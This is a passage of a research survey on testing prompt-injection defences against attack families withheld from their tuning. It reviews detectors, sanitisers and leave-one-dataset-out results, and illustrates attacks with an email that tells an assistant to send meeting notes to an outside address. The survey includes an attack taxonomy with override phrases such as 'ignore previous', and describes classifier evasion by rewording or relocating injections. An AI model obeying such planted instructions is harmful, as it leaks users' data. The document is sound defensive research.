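# Testing prompt-injection defences on attack forms left out of their tuning

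## Prompt injection, tuned defences and what makes an attack form new

Prompt injection is an attack on applications that run on a large language model. The attacker supplies text that gets the model to follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. This is possible because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the material it should work on as one run of text, and current models do not reliably distinguish instructions from material. OWASP, a foundation that ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications in every edition since 2023, according to *SoK*, a survey of how attackers build injections (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026).

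Developers tune many of their defences on example attacks. A defence that stops all of those examples may be responding to what makes a text an injection, or only to the phrases, layouts and positions that the examples happened to share. Telling these apart requires an attack that is built differently, so testers leave some attack forms out of tuning and save them for the test.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction in material the model will read, without using the assistant directly. For example, a user asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a supplier, and below the delivery dates the sender has added a line telling the assistant to send the notes of Monday's meeting to an outside address. The injection succeeds if the assistant sends them. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early study of indirect injection, listed emails to personal assistants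 among the ways to deliver one. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the assistant's input box, for example to make it reveal the operator's confidential instructions. Both differ from a jailbreak, which targets the model's safety training to obtain content the model would normally refuse, though prompt injections and jailbreaks overlap and share many techniques.

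EchoLeak, a real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used an email to extract data without any click by the victim. The instructions were addressed to the human recipient and phrased as routine steps, which Damianakis and Psounis describe as a way to get them past a classifier. A classifier trained only on commands addressed to assistants would have little basis for flagging such a message.

### Four defences and their use of example attacks

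For these tests, tuning means any use of example attacks to shape a defence, whether by training weights, writing rules, editing a prompt or setting a threshold.

A detector reads the supplier's email before the assistant does and returns a score, and the application blocks the email if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors are classifiers that developers train on texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) examined three released classifiers, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Other detectors, known as probes, take the model's internal activations as input instead of the text. In both cases the weights depend on the example attacks used in training, and the threshold also depends on example attacks if the developer sets it by checking which ones get caught.

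A text sanitiser removes or rewrites the suspicious part of the email and passes on the rest, so the user still gets a summary. Developers may write its rules by hand or train a model to do the editing. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, wrote a rule-based sanitiser for a model that sorts texts into named options. They based its rules on four groups of attacks: five imperative sentences, five ways of inserting an option's name into the text, character noise such as invisible spaces, and neutral filler. They froze the code before running it against anything else.

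Fine-tuning changes the assistant's model itself. The developer trains it on inputs that contain injected instructions, paired with the correct responses, until it tends to summarise the supplier's email and ignore the planted line. The best-known methods, StruQ and SecAlign, use a narrow range of example attacks. *LocalAlign* (2026), which proposes its own method, notes that StruQ and Meta's version of SecAlign both rely on injections built from templates or designed by hand.

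A judge model is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether an email contains instructions aimed at the assistant. Although nobody trains its weights for the job, a developer who collects the attacks it missed, adds a sentence about them to the prompt and tries again has still tuned it. The finished prompt may not show how many rounds that took. Biswas found that an instruction-tuned model used as a judge had the same blind spot as the three classifiers for planted instructions that change how the assistant answers (reply in cipher, say) without containing anything harmful. Unlike a plain classifier, a judge also follows instructions, so the attacker's text in its input could manipulate it.

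### The parts of an injection

Suppose the supplier's email reads as an ordinary delivery notice, but halfway down is a block laid out like a system message, with an instruction to send Monday's meeting notes to the address below before summarising. Four things in this email can vary separately. The goal is to get the notes out of the company. The wording is the exact words used. The structure is how the attacker built the injection, which here means imitating a system message, writing in unencoded English, placing the block halfway down and delivering it by email. The carrier text is the surrounding delivery notice.

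Published breakdowns of prompt injection divide attacks into similar parts. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) built its attacks from three: a framework that blends in with the application's normal input, a separator that breaks off the preceding context, and a disruptor that holds the malicious request. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, extends this to seven components. Five are parts of the text (carrier, concealment, context-break, privilege escalation and payload), and the other two are the routes by which the text gets in and results get out. McHugh, who works at a security vendor, also separates an attack's intent from its wording, since many wordings can lead to the same tool call, and wants analysts to label attacks by intent. Such labels suit someone tracking a campaign, but an evaluator cannot tell from them alone whether the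 defence has already been exposed to a test attack's structure.

Researchers disagree about what counts as part of an attack's structure. Damianakis and Psounis use "construction" for how an attacker builds the injected text, and they treat placement and channel separately as matters of delivery. That distinction is tidy for classifying texts, but a wider definition that includes placement and channel works better for testing a tuned defence, because a detector can learn the position "last line of an email" as easily as it can learn a phrase.

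### Degrees of novelty

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a structure. Tuned families are those a defence could learn from, while held-out families are withheld by the evaluator until the final test. Attacks described as "unseen" may differ from the tuned ones slightly or substantially, and how informative the test is depends on how much they differ.

The smallest change to an attack is a new goal in an old template. For example, the email keeps its fake system message but now tells the assistant to delete a calendar entry. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, needed a set of such variations because the released prompts for one attack shared a single underlying request and differed mainly in the strings appended to them. The researchers therefore joined 850 different requests to the same attack construction. This produced 850 new goals but no new structure,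 so a benchmark's size alone doesn't show how many attack forms it covers.

A paraphrase keeps an attack's goal and structure but changes the words, which need not weaken the attack. *GitInject* (2026), which targets AI assistants in software-build pipelines, used a language model to write ten paraphrases of each of two attack texts for each of two places. All 20 paraphrases in a configuration file succeeded and all 20 in the body of a pull request (a proposed code change) failed, just as the originals had. The test used one model, with a single run per paraphrase and no tuned defence. Still, it suggests that if a detector catches the original email but misses its paraphrase, the rewording has evaded the defence without weakening the attack.

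The next level of novelty is a new template within a known family, where the attacker writes a new command of a kind already used in tuning. Khan and P tuned on five imperative sentences and held out five others, which they list as a separate held-out family. The ordering used here treats those five as new templates in a known family, because both sets consist of commands appended to a text. Their imitated chat markup and claims of authority do count as new families. In a claim of authority, the attacker gives no order and only states that a senior reviewer has confirmed the answer. The equivalent in the supplier's email would be a statement that the IT department has already approved the transfer of the notes.

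An attacker can also leave the injection as it is and change the carrier format, for example by moving the line from a paragraph of the email into a table cell or an HTML comment that readers won't see. Collections of attacks cover these formats very unevenly. Of the 38,675 attacked web pages that *BrowseSafe++* (2026) counts, 11,105 have the injection in an inline paragraph, 246 in an HTML comment and 100 in a table cell. A detector could therefore do badly on every table cell with little effect on its average score.

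The largest step is a new input channel, where the instruction reaches the assistant through a calendar invitation, a search tool's output or the tool's own description instead of an email. Biswas addresses a version of this step by separating standalone prompts from instructions inside emails and tables, and argues that scoring an instruction without its host document does not measure detection of indirect injection.

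This order ranks attacks by how much of them changes, which may not match how hard they are to stop. A defence can fail on a paraphrase but still stop attacks from a new family. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector four times, each time leaving out one of four attack families, and reports that it caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family with no false alarms. All four families try to extract the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, so the detector may have recognised that shared goal despite the unfamiliar structure. That is a legitimate way to detect an attack, but it gives little evidence that the detector would catch an email that asks for something else.

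Test attacks are called in-distribution when they have the same source or structure as the tuning data, and out-of-distribution when their source or structure differs. These terms mean little until the evaluator names the property that differs, and in practice several properties tend to differ at once.

The idea comes from both machine learning and security research. Machine-learning researchers who study domain generalisation train a model on several sources of data and test it on one they left out. When the sources are collections of attacks, this is called leave-one-dataset-out. Biswas cites concurrent work in which it gave scores several points lower than ordinary splits did. Security researchers hold out types of attack instead. Khan and P cite work on adversarial examples by Carlini and Wagner and by Tramèr and colleagues for the view that little can be learned from testing a defence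 on the attack it was built from. A study can follow one practice without the other. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) observes that TaskTracker, a detector that reads activations, was evaluated on held-out attack types, but its training and test data came from the same datasets.

### What attack families look like

In *AttackEval*, Wang (2026) sorted injections into ten categories under three classes and wrote 25 prompts for each category. The prompts target an email assistant. The table applies each category to the supplier's message.

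| Class | Category | How it would look in the email |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Direct override | An order to ignore earlier instructions and send the notes |
| Syntactic | Role impersonation | A new persona for the assistant, free of its usual limits |
| Syntactic | Obfuscation | The order in Base64 code, look-alike letters or digits for letters |
| Syntactic | Instruction wrapping | The order inside a block of JSON, XML or program comments |
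| Contextual | Context tampering | A false notice that the summary is complete, then a new task |
| Contextual | Payload splitting | Fragments over several messages, each harmless alone |
| Semantic/social | Emotional manipulation | A plea from a sender in distress who needs the notes now |
| Semantic/social | Reward framing | Flattery: the best assistants would send them |
| Semantic/social | Threat coercion | A warning of what follows if the assistant refuses |
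| Semantic/social | Narrative tampering | A game or story in which the rules do not apply |

Wang's categories are more useful than the measurements. Wang ran the prompts through a rule-based simulation, with no live language model, and counted a prompt as successful if it got past the filter. The success rates for combined attacks were calculated from a formula with a bonus term added, not observed. Oddly, 76% of obfuscation prompts pass the strongest filter but only 72% pass the second-strongest, although Wang describes the strongest as the second-strongest plus an extra check.

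What counts as held out depends on how a scheme classifies attacks. Wang classes personas as syntactic attacks and fictional settings as semantic ones. Damianakis and Psounis, who have six classes, put both in a single class because both replace the situation in which the model judges a request. An evaluator who holds out Wang's semantic class would therefore test on fictional settings but leave personas in the tuning data, although the other scheme puts them in the same class. Attacks can also belong to several classes at once. In the 4,663 benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, the median template combines two classes and three techniques, and only 38.3% belong to a single class. Removing a family from tuning therefore means removing the mixtures that contain it as well.

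### Three levels of memorisation

Memorisation here means that a defence stops the attacks it was tuned on by relying on remembered strings, templates or surface cues, and that this success does not carry over to attacks with new structures. Memorisation occurs at different depths, and detecting each depth requires a different test.

Memorising strings is the shallowest way for a defence to recognise attacks. The simplest filter in Wang's simulation is a list of phrases such as "ignore previous" and "override", and an attacker can evade it by saying the same thing in other words. A trained classifier can come to depend on particular phrases in much the same way without being given a list. Testing it on paraphrased attacks is enough to reveal this.

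A defence that has learned templates recognises a fixed frame with a slot for the request. It will catch the supplier's email whether the attacker asks for meeting notes or invoices, and may still catch it after some rewording, but it will miss a new template from the same family. Such a defence can perform well in practice for a while. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and validated about 15,300 injections, most of which came from a small number of recurring templates. Testing on a sample of that traffic would mostly measure recall of those templates.

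Surface cues go deepest. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the tuning data without being what makes a text an injection. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, study three: the position of a passage in the prompt, the presence of certain trigger words, and an unfamiliar topic. They put the condition in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $x$ be a prompt, $z$ its label (attack or harmless) and $\phi(x)$ a surface feature. If

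$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x); z)$$

in the training data, then training can reach a low error by way of $\phi$ and pay little attention to intent. If the injections in a training set nearly always sit at the end of the email, "reject what comes last" is a cheap and accurate rule, until a harmless email ends with a request.

The effect can account for nearly all of a good score. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes that are usually evaluated by comparing the moment of an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversation. In that setting, published probes reach an AUC (defined below) of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data. Simple statistics of the conversation, mostly position, reached 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the injection's content.

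Holding out attack families does not always reveal that a defence relies on a cue, because the families can share that cue. In Biswas's indirect tests, every injected instruction comes at the end of its document, so a detector tuned to flag text at the end would pass on any family. Varying the position of the attacks helps, as does including harmless text that contains the cue.

### The metrics

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but papers count it in different ways. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for comparing attacks and defences, counts the cases in which the model completes the injected task, as judged by a language model that was right in 98 of 100 cases checked by hand. Wang counts prompts that pass a filter. Khan and P count only the items that their model answers correctly when it is not under attack.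 Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and held-out testing should compare tuned and held-out attack families within one set-up.

A defence that blocks all email has an attack success rate of zero, so an evaluation also needs the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a defence flags or refuses. Geng and colleagues report that the detector Attention Tracker held attack success to 1% or less on average, while performance on unattacked inputs fell from 74% to 15%.

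Detection at 1% false positives is the share of attacks a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. With 1,000 harmless emails, the developer sets the threshold so that ten score above it, then counts how many attacks also score above it. Biswas sets thresholds this way on harmless standalone prompts, then applies them unchanged to new kinds of attack. The threshold guarantees the 1% rate only on the kind of harmless text used to set it. On business email the false-positive rate could be higher or lower, so an evaluator has to measure it again. Biswas reports the false-negative rate, which is the share of attacks missed.

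AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can make them look better than they are in practice. A mailbox receives far more harmless email than attacks, so only thresholds with very few false alarms are useful, but AUC averages over all thresholds.

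### The gap and the transfer ratio

The simplest sign of memorisation is the attack success rate on held-out families minus the rate on tuned families, measured with the defence in place. This gap can mislead on its own because families differ in strength even without a defence, so part of the gap may have existed before the defence was added. In Geng and colleagues' tests, injected tasks succeeded against an undefended model 56% of the time when sent plainly and 72% when wrapped in a combination of known attack templates.

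The remedy is to measure all four rates, with and without the defence for each group of families. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Families | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with it | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 50% | 5% | 90% |
| Held-out | 60% | 45% | 25% |

With the defence, the gap is 40 percentage points. Ten of those existed beforehand, since the held-out attacks already succeeded 60% of the time against 50%. The remaining 30 points arose because the defence removed nine tenths of the successes on the families it was tuned on and a quarter of them on the others. Dividing one relative cut by the other gives the transfer ratio. With $b$ for the success rate before the defence, $d$ for the rate with it, and subscripts for held-out and tuned families,

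$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{(b_{\text{held-out}} - d_{\text{held-out}})/b_{\text{held-out}}}{(b_{\text{tuned}} - d_{\text{tuned}})/b_{\text{tuned}}} = \frac{0.25}{0.90} \approx 0.28$$

A ratio of 1 means that the protection carried over in full, and 0 means that none of it did. A negative ratio means that the defence made held-out attacks more successful than they were without it. If an evaluator scores a detector only on the attacks it catches, every attack counts as successful when there is no detector, so the ratio is the detection rate on held-out families divided by the rate on tuned ones.

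The transfer ratio is simple arithmetic for comparing published results, not an established metric. It does not show how good the defence is. A defence that cuts attack success by a tenth on both groups scores 1 but is close to useless. When the cut on tuned families is small, a few attacks either way can also change the ratio a lot. The four underlying rates should therefore appear beside the ratio. A low ratio does not establish memorisation without further controls, because the held-out attacks may be harder for any defence to stop.

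## Detectors retrained with whole datasets left out

To know which attacks a released detector was trained on, an evaluator has to reconstruct its training data, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does for one published model. Leave-one-dataset-out testing avoids this problem because the evaluator retrains the detector for each dataset left out. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) use the method in *Gate AI* as one of ten checks on their own detector. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, focuses on the method and also tries to explain why scores drop when a dataset is left out.

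### The procedure

Fomin assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of which are labelled as attacks. That label covers injections hidden in emails, tables and tool outputs, but also jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and plain requests for harmful content. Most of the harmless prompts are business emails from the Enron archive and everyday instructions to chatbots.

The detector is a linear probe on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. For Llama-3.1-8B, these activations are a list of 4,096 numbers. Logistic regression gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a score. Fomin kept the classifier simple so that differences in the results would come from the testing method and not from the detector's design. The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, and two sizes of Qwen-3.5.

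Ordinary five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together, trains on four fifths of them and tests on the rest, so every dataset has prompts on both sides. Leave-one-dataset-out divides the prompts by source. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole collection and $D_i$ the dataset left out, then

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\; D_i\right)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained on everything except $D_i$. Two password-extraction datasets share the same system prompt, so Fomin treats them as one, which leaves 17 rounds. For single datasets the metric is accuracy. AUC needs both attacks and harmless text, and eleven of the 17 datasets have only one or the other, so Fomin also pools the scores from all rounds and computes one AUC over them.

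### How far the scores fall

On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC is 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out of training. This drop of 8.4 points means that the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outscores an attack rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC drops by 8.0 points on Gemma, 15.4 on the larger Qwen model and 16.5 on the smaller one. All four models score above 0.99 in cross-validation, so those scores did not indicate which would drop most.

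Pooling scores from 17 different classifiers into one AUC can make the gap look larger than it should. If one classifier gives low scores to every prompt, the pooled AUC falls even when that classifier ranks its own test set well. This probably matters, because the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Duplicate prompts could have the opposite effect. An audit found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates shared between harmless datasets, so a copy of a left-out prompt could remain in training. Fomin notes that removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap.

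Six of the datasets come with an official test set, which allows a direct comparison. The middle column below gives accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training, and the last column gives accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Source in training | Source left out |
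|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Mosscap contains only attacks, so its accuracy is a detection rate and the transfer ratio is 79.4 / 99.5, or about 0.80. Enron contains only harmless email, so its errors are false positives, which rise from 0.8% to 17.4%. A company that installed this probe without training it on business email might find one in six harmless messages blocked.

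The result for a given dataset also depends heavily on which model the probe reads, and at which layer and token. InjecAgent is a set of attacks in which the injected instruction arrives in a tool's response. With InjecAgent left out of training, the probe catches 98.9% of it on Llama-3.1-8B and none of it on the smaller Qwen model. On Llama-3.3-70B, it catches 28.7% at one layer and 64.8% at another. For LLMail, a set of injections in emails, detection on Llama-3.1-8B falls from 71.4% to 29.1% if the probe reads the activations four tokens later. A single low score on a left-out dataset is therefore weak evidence that its attacks are hard to detect.

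The AUC of 0.912 also does not show how much the probe's detection rate falls at strict thresholds. When the threshold is set to flag 3% of harmless prompts, the probe catches 60.4% of indirect injections from left-out datasets, but at 0.4% it catches only 20.5%. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 catches 37.3% at the same 0.4% false-positive rate.

### Recognising the source instead of the attack

Fomin's proposed explanation starts with the benchmark, in which six datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. In cross-validation, a classifier that can identify which of these datasets a prompt came from can label it correctly. It could learn that Enron's email headers mean "harmless" and that Mosscap's password prompt means "attack", and score almost perfectly without learning anything about injection.

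The sources are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, using features from a sparse autoencoder, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a very large number of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each stands for one concept. With the raw activations instead, accuracy was 89.1%. Information about the source is therefore available to an attack detector, though the detector may not use it.

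To find out whether it does, Fomin trained the attack detector on the autoencoder's features and watched what happened to each feature's coefficient when a dataset was missing. Let $w_j$ be the coefficient of feature $j$ with all the data and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its coefficient with dataset $i$ left out. The retention of the feature is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

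Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has three datasets and two features each have a coefficient of 2.0 when all three are included.

| Feature | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05 |

The classifier relies on feature 1 whichever dataset is left out. It treated feature 2 as a sign of attack almost entirely because of dataset C. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest coefficients are shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) are on Gemma.

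These shares depend on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%. Low retention means that a feature's weight depends on one dataset, which could be because the feature is spurious or because the attack is rare in the benchmark. For example, if only one dataset contains injections in tool outputs, a feature that correctly responds to them will lose its coefficient when that dataset is left out, just as a shortcut would.

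Fomin divides the 14 shortcuts into two kinds. Eight are pure dataset shortcuts, which are active about as often on harmless prompts as on attacks and help the classifier only by identifying the source, as email formatting does. The other six are context-dependent, which means they are active much more often on attacks, but only because of which datasets are in the pool. A role-play feature would behave this way if the pool held a large jailbreak collection full of invented personas and hardly any harmless fiction. Context-dependent shortcuts are harder to spot because they would look genuine in a simple check of how often a feature appears in attacks. The division is sensitive to the cutoff, though. Fomin counts a feature as much more active on attacks if it fires at least 1.5 times as often on them, and raising that to twice as often leaves 13 pure shortcuts and one context-dependent.

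### Attempts to close the gap

If these 14 features caused the gap, removing them should improve the scores on left-out datasets. But the average AUC over the datasets that mix attacks and harmless text barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore describes the analysis as diagnostic and does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The test does not rule shortcuts out either, because the autoencoder has 131,072 features, and removing 14 would change little if nearly all of the sources can be recognised in many different ways.

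Half the prompts in Jayavibhav are attacks, so knowing that a prompt comes from that dataset does not help the classifier label it. Yet across five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, accuracy averages 12.5 points lower in leave-one-dataset-out testing than in cross-validation. Recognising the source cannot fully explain this gap, so the classifier must also be learning patterns that separate attacks from harmless prompts within one dataset but do not hold in others.

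Fomin then tried seven remedies, most of them standard in research on domain generalisation:

- Adversarial training, which penalises the classifier when its internal representation reveals the source, raised overall accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.4 points, with large swings on individual datasets.
- Three schemes that give some prompts more weight than others, to even out the sizes of datasets or of attack categories, lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0 points.
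- Balancing attacks and harmless prompts changed nothing, but the original set-up already did a version of this.
- Setting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma to zero gained 0.7 points.
- Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the source cost 1.75 points.

These are changes in accuracy, so they cannot be subtracted from a gap in AUC, but they are too small for that to matter much. Fomin describes the tuning of the remedies as reasonable but not exhaustive.

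The last remedy, deleting 16 directions that identify a source, is the most informative, because deleting 16 random directions lowered performance by only 0.02 points. The remedy raised detection of LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered detection of InjecAgent by 34.4. Fomin concludes that the directions that identify a source partly overlap with those that identify an attack. Consistent with this, 9.2% of the detector's weight lies in the 16 deleted directions, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance.

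Some overlap was probably unavoidable with this benchmark, because every prompt in Mosscap is an attempt to extract a password and hardly any other dataset contains such attempts. The prompts that come from Mosscap are therefore nearly the same as the prompts that try to extract a password, and no reweighting or projection can separate properties that always occur together in the data. Separating them would require harmless prompts in Mosscap's format and password attacks in other formats.

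### What else changes along with the dataset

Leaving out a dataset changes more than the attack structures seen in training. Enron is the clearest case. It contains no attacks, so the rise in false positives when it is left out must come from the harmless text. Without Enron, most of the emails left in training come from LLMail, where every email is an attack, and from BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, code and tables that is 95% attacks. The classifier may plausibly have learned to treat email as suspicious.

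In Fomin's benchmark, InjecAgent comes with tool descriptions in the model's own function-calling format, so leaving it out also removes a layout along with a type of attack. Datasets also differ in what they label as an attack. AdvBench consists of direct requests for harmful content, which count as attacks although they contain no injected instruction, and a classifier trained mainly on injections has no basis for flagging them. An attack structure can also remain in the training data after a dataset is removed. When AdvBench is left out, HarmBench stays in, and it also consists largely of direct harmful requests.

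Fomin also left out whole categories to see how much the other datasets in the same category help. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with both AdvBench and HarmBench left out. Accuracy on indirect injection barely changed (62.3% and 61.6%), and detection of LLMail improved by 9.9 points when Fomin also removed BIPIA and InjecAgent. So the classifier had learned little from those two datasets that helped it detect the third. Accuracy on jailbreaks barely changed either (70.8% and 69.8%), but this is weaker evidence because the mixed datasets contain jailbreaks and seem to have stayed in training.

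Other studies changed the topic but not the construction of the attack, and their detectors' performance barely dropped. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector for injections that wait for a trigger. The researchers trained it on Enron emails and tested it on 100-word excerpts from other corpora, including Wikipedia and Hillary Clinton's emails, with the injection always in the middle of the document. The AUC never fell below 0.9996. *AlignSentinel* (2026) split eight domains, such as coding, shopping and messaging, into two groups to test transfer from one to the other, and one version of its detector made almost no errors. A change of topic therefore probably doesn't explain most of Fomin's gap, although the detectors and data differ too much for a strict comparison.

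*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) tested TaskTracker, an earlier detector, on attacks unlike its training examples, with most other things similar. The researchers recorded a model's activations before and after it read a document, and trained a linear probe on the difference. For the training data, they took paragraphs from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and inserted ordinary tasks such as trivia questions into some of them. The test documents contained jailbreaks, malicious requests and phrases like "ignore previous prompts", none of which were in the training data. At the best layers, the probe's AUC was above 0.99 on all six models.

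Unlike in Fomin's benchmark, the clean and poisoned documents here come from the same sources, so recognising the source does not reveal the label. To check for a cruder cue, Abdelnabi and colleagues also added questions to the clean documents, phrased as a natural part of the text. Scores for probes on the early layers of one model then dropped to around 0.6, while scores for those on later layers stayed near 0.99.

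Fomin objects that TaskTracker's training and test data came from the same datasets. This is only partly right, because some of the test paragraphs came from HotpotQA, another question-answering dataset, and the injected requests came from collections kept out of training. But the researchers built the training and test documents the same way, by inserting a task into a short factual passage. When they tested on a private collection of about 13,000 examples, with longer documents, unusual encodings, tool use and subtler phrasing, the AUC on one model fell from 0.996 to 0.934. Retraining on data from that collection raised it to 0.989. The six-point loss is close to Fomin's 8.4, and it appeared only when the researchers changed how the examples were made as well as what the attacks asked for.

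### Word counts against neural networks

Two smaller studies test how much of a detector's score comes from wording by comparing the detector with a simple model that relies only on wording. Their comparison models use TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases and gives more weight to the rarer ones.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, a preprint from the University of Nottingham, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset. The experiments were small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers tested each detector on new prompts from those sources and on three combinations of datasets that they hadn't used for training or setting thresholds. One combination pairs injections with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The table gives the average AUC over three training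 splits. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two small language models, as classifiers. They kept the embedding model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of it.

| Test data | Word counts | Fixed embeddings | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 0.896 | 0.933 | 0.982 | 0.986 |
| HarmBench and Alpaca | 0.673 | 0.828 | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| Injections and NotInject | 0.923 | 0.647 | 0.834 | 0.878 |
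| Qualifire | 0.743 | 0.803 | 0.840 | 0.815 |

The fine-tuned models lose 10 to 17 points on the new sources. In the third row, the word-count model beats every neural model and even does better than on familiar data. Akinrele and Gowda attribute this to explicit override phrases in the attacks, which are easy for a word-based model to detect. However, adding flags for override language and similar cues raised the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.920 on familiar sources but lowered it from 0.923 to 0.778 on this set. The harmless prompts also contain such language, so the model's high score probably came from some other difference in vocabulary between the two datasets.

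At a 1% false-positive rate, DeBERTa detects 74% of attacks from familiar sources, but about a third of those in the first two new sets and 10% of those in Qualifire. The 74% is a rough figure because the familiar test set has only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allows no false positives.

The other study is a personal project with public code and no sign of peer review. In *Prompt-Injection Classification*, Behring (2026) trained detectors on four collections of direct injections, leaving out one collection at a time. The project's summary page, *prompt-injection-detection-prototype* (2026), reports an AUC of 0.992 for a word-count model and 0.993 for a fine-tuned transformer on sources seen in training. The transformer's extra capacity made almost no difference, which suggests that wording alone is enough to separate attacks from harmless text in these collections.

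Behring then pooled five datasets of other kinds, among them BIPIA, InjecAgent and NotInject. The transformer's AUC fell to 0.383 and the word-count model's to 0.371, with confidence intervals well below 0.5, the level of random guessing. An AUC of 0.38 means that the harmless prompt gets a higher score than the attack in 62% of pairs, so reversing the detector's verdicts would improve its results. A probe on the same transformer without fine-tuning had done worse on familiar sources (0.907) but stayed just above chance on the pooled data, at 0.515.

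Behring attributes these results to the detectors having learned the vocabulary of direct injection. NotInject, which makes up almost half of the harmless prompts, is full of that vocabulary and scores high, while the indirect injections in BIPIA and InjecAgent lack it and score low. This explanation is plausible, but Behring has not tested it against the scores of individual prompts.

The choice of test data also contributes to the fall. Of the 412 attacks in the pool, 300 are harmful questions of the kind used to test jailbreaks. These questions do not try to override instructions, and the detectors had not been trained to flag them. The AUC of 0.38 therefore reflects both a failure to recognise new forms of injection and a change in what counts as an attack.

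The rounds in which Behring left out one collection of direct injections are easier to interpret because only the source of the attacks is new, not the kind. The fine-tuned transformer caught 93.4% of attacks from familiar collections and 62.5% from the one left out, a transfer ratio of 0.67. A change of source alone therefore accounts for much of the loss.

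## Defences tested on attack families kept out of their design

Leaving a dataset out of training removes its formatting, harmless text and way of labelling along with its attacks. Khan and P separated the attacks from these other features in *Antares-Smaug* by making every attack an edit of one of the same 566 texts. An attacked text and its harmless version differ only in the edit, so a defence cannot score well by recognising where a text came from. Any difference between two attack families must come from the edits.

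### A model that picks from named options

The target is Laya, an open-weight model that generates no text. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes it, Laya takes a text and a question with several named options, and returns a probability for each option. A company could use such a model to sort support tickets and let software act on the result. A sentence that a customer adds to the ticket may still push Laya towards the option the customer wants.

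Khan and P count an attack as successful when the model ranks the attacker's option first. For edits that favour no particular option, such as typos, they measure the share of correct answers lost. Most of the results below concern a model they call v1, which they fine-tuned from Laya on 2,818 synthetic examples, 109 of them containing a written injection. It answers 87.1% of the unattacked items correctly.

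They wrote all thirteen attack families before running anything, and used only four of them to design the defences. The table shows each family's success against v1 with no further defence.

| Role | Attack family | Success against v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Commands to answer with a given option | 24.1% |
| Tuned | The option's name inserted as a label or data field | 21.8% |
| Tuned | Character noise: typos, capitals, look-alike letters, invisible spaces | 19.1% (answers lost) |
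| Tuned | Neutral filler | 15.9% (answers lost) |
| Held-out | Commands in new wordings | 36.3% |
| Held-out | Imitated chat markup and model replies | 36.6% |
| Held-out | Claims that someone has confirmed the answer | 37.5% |
| Held-out | A sentence added to an option's description | 1.6% |
| Held-out | A decoy option or a fake question | 10.6% |
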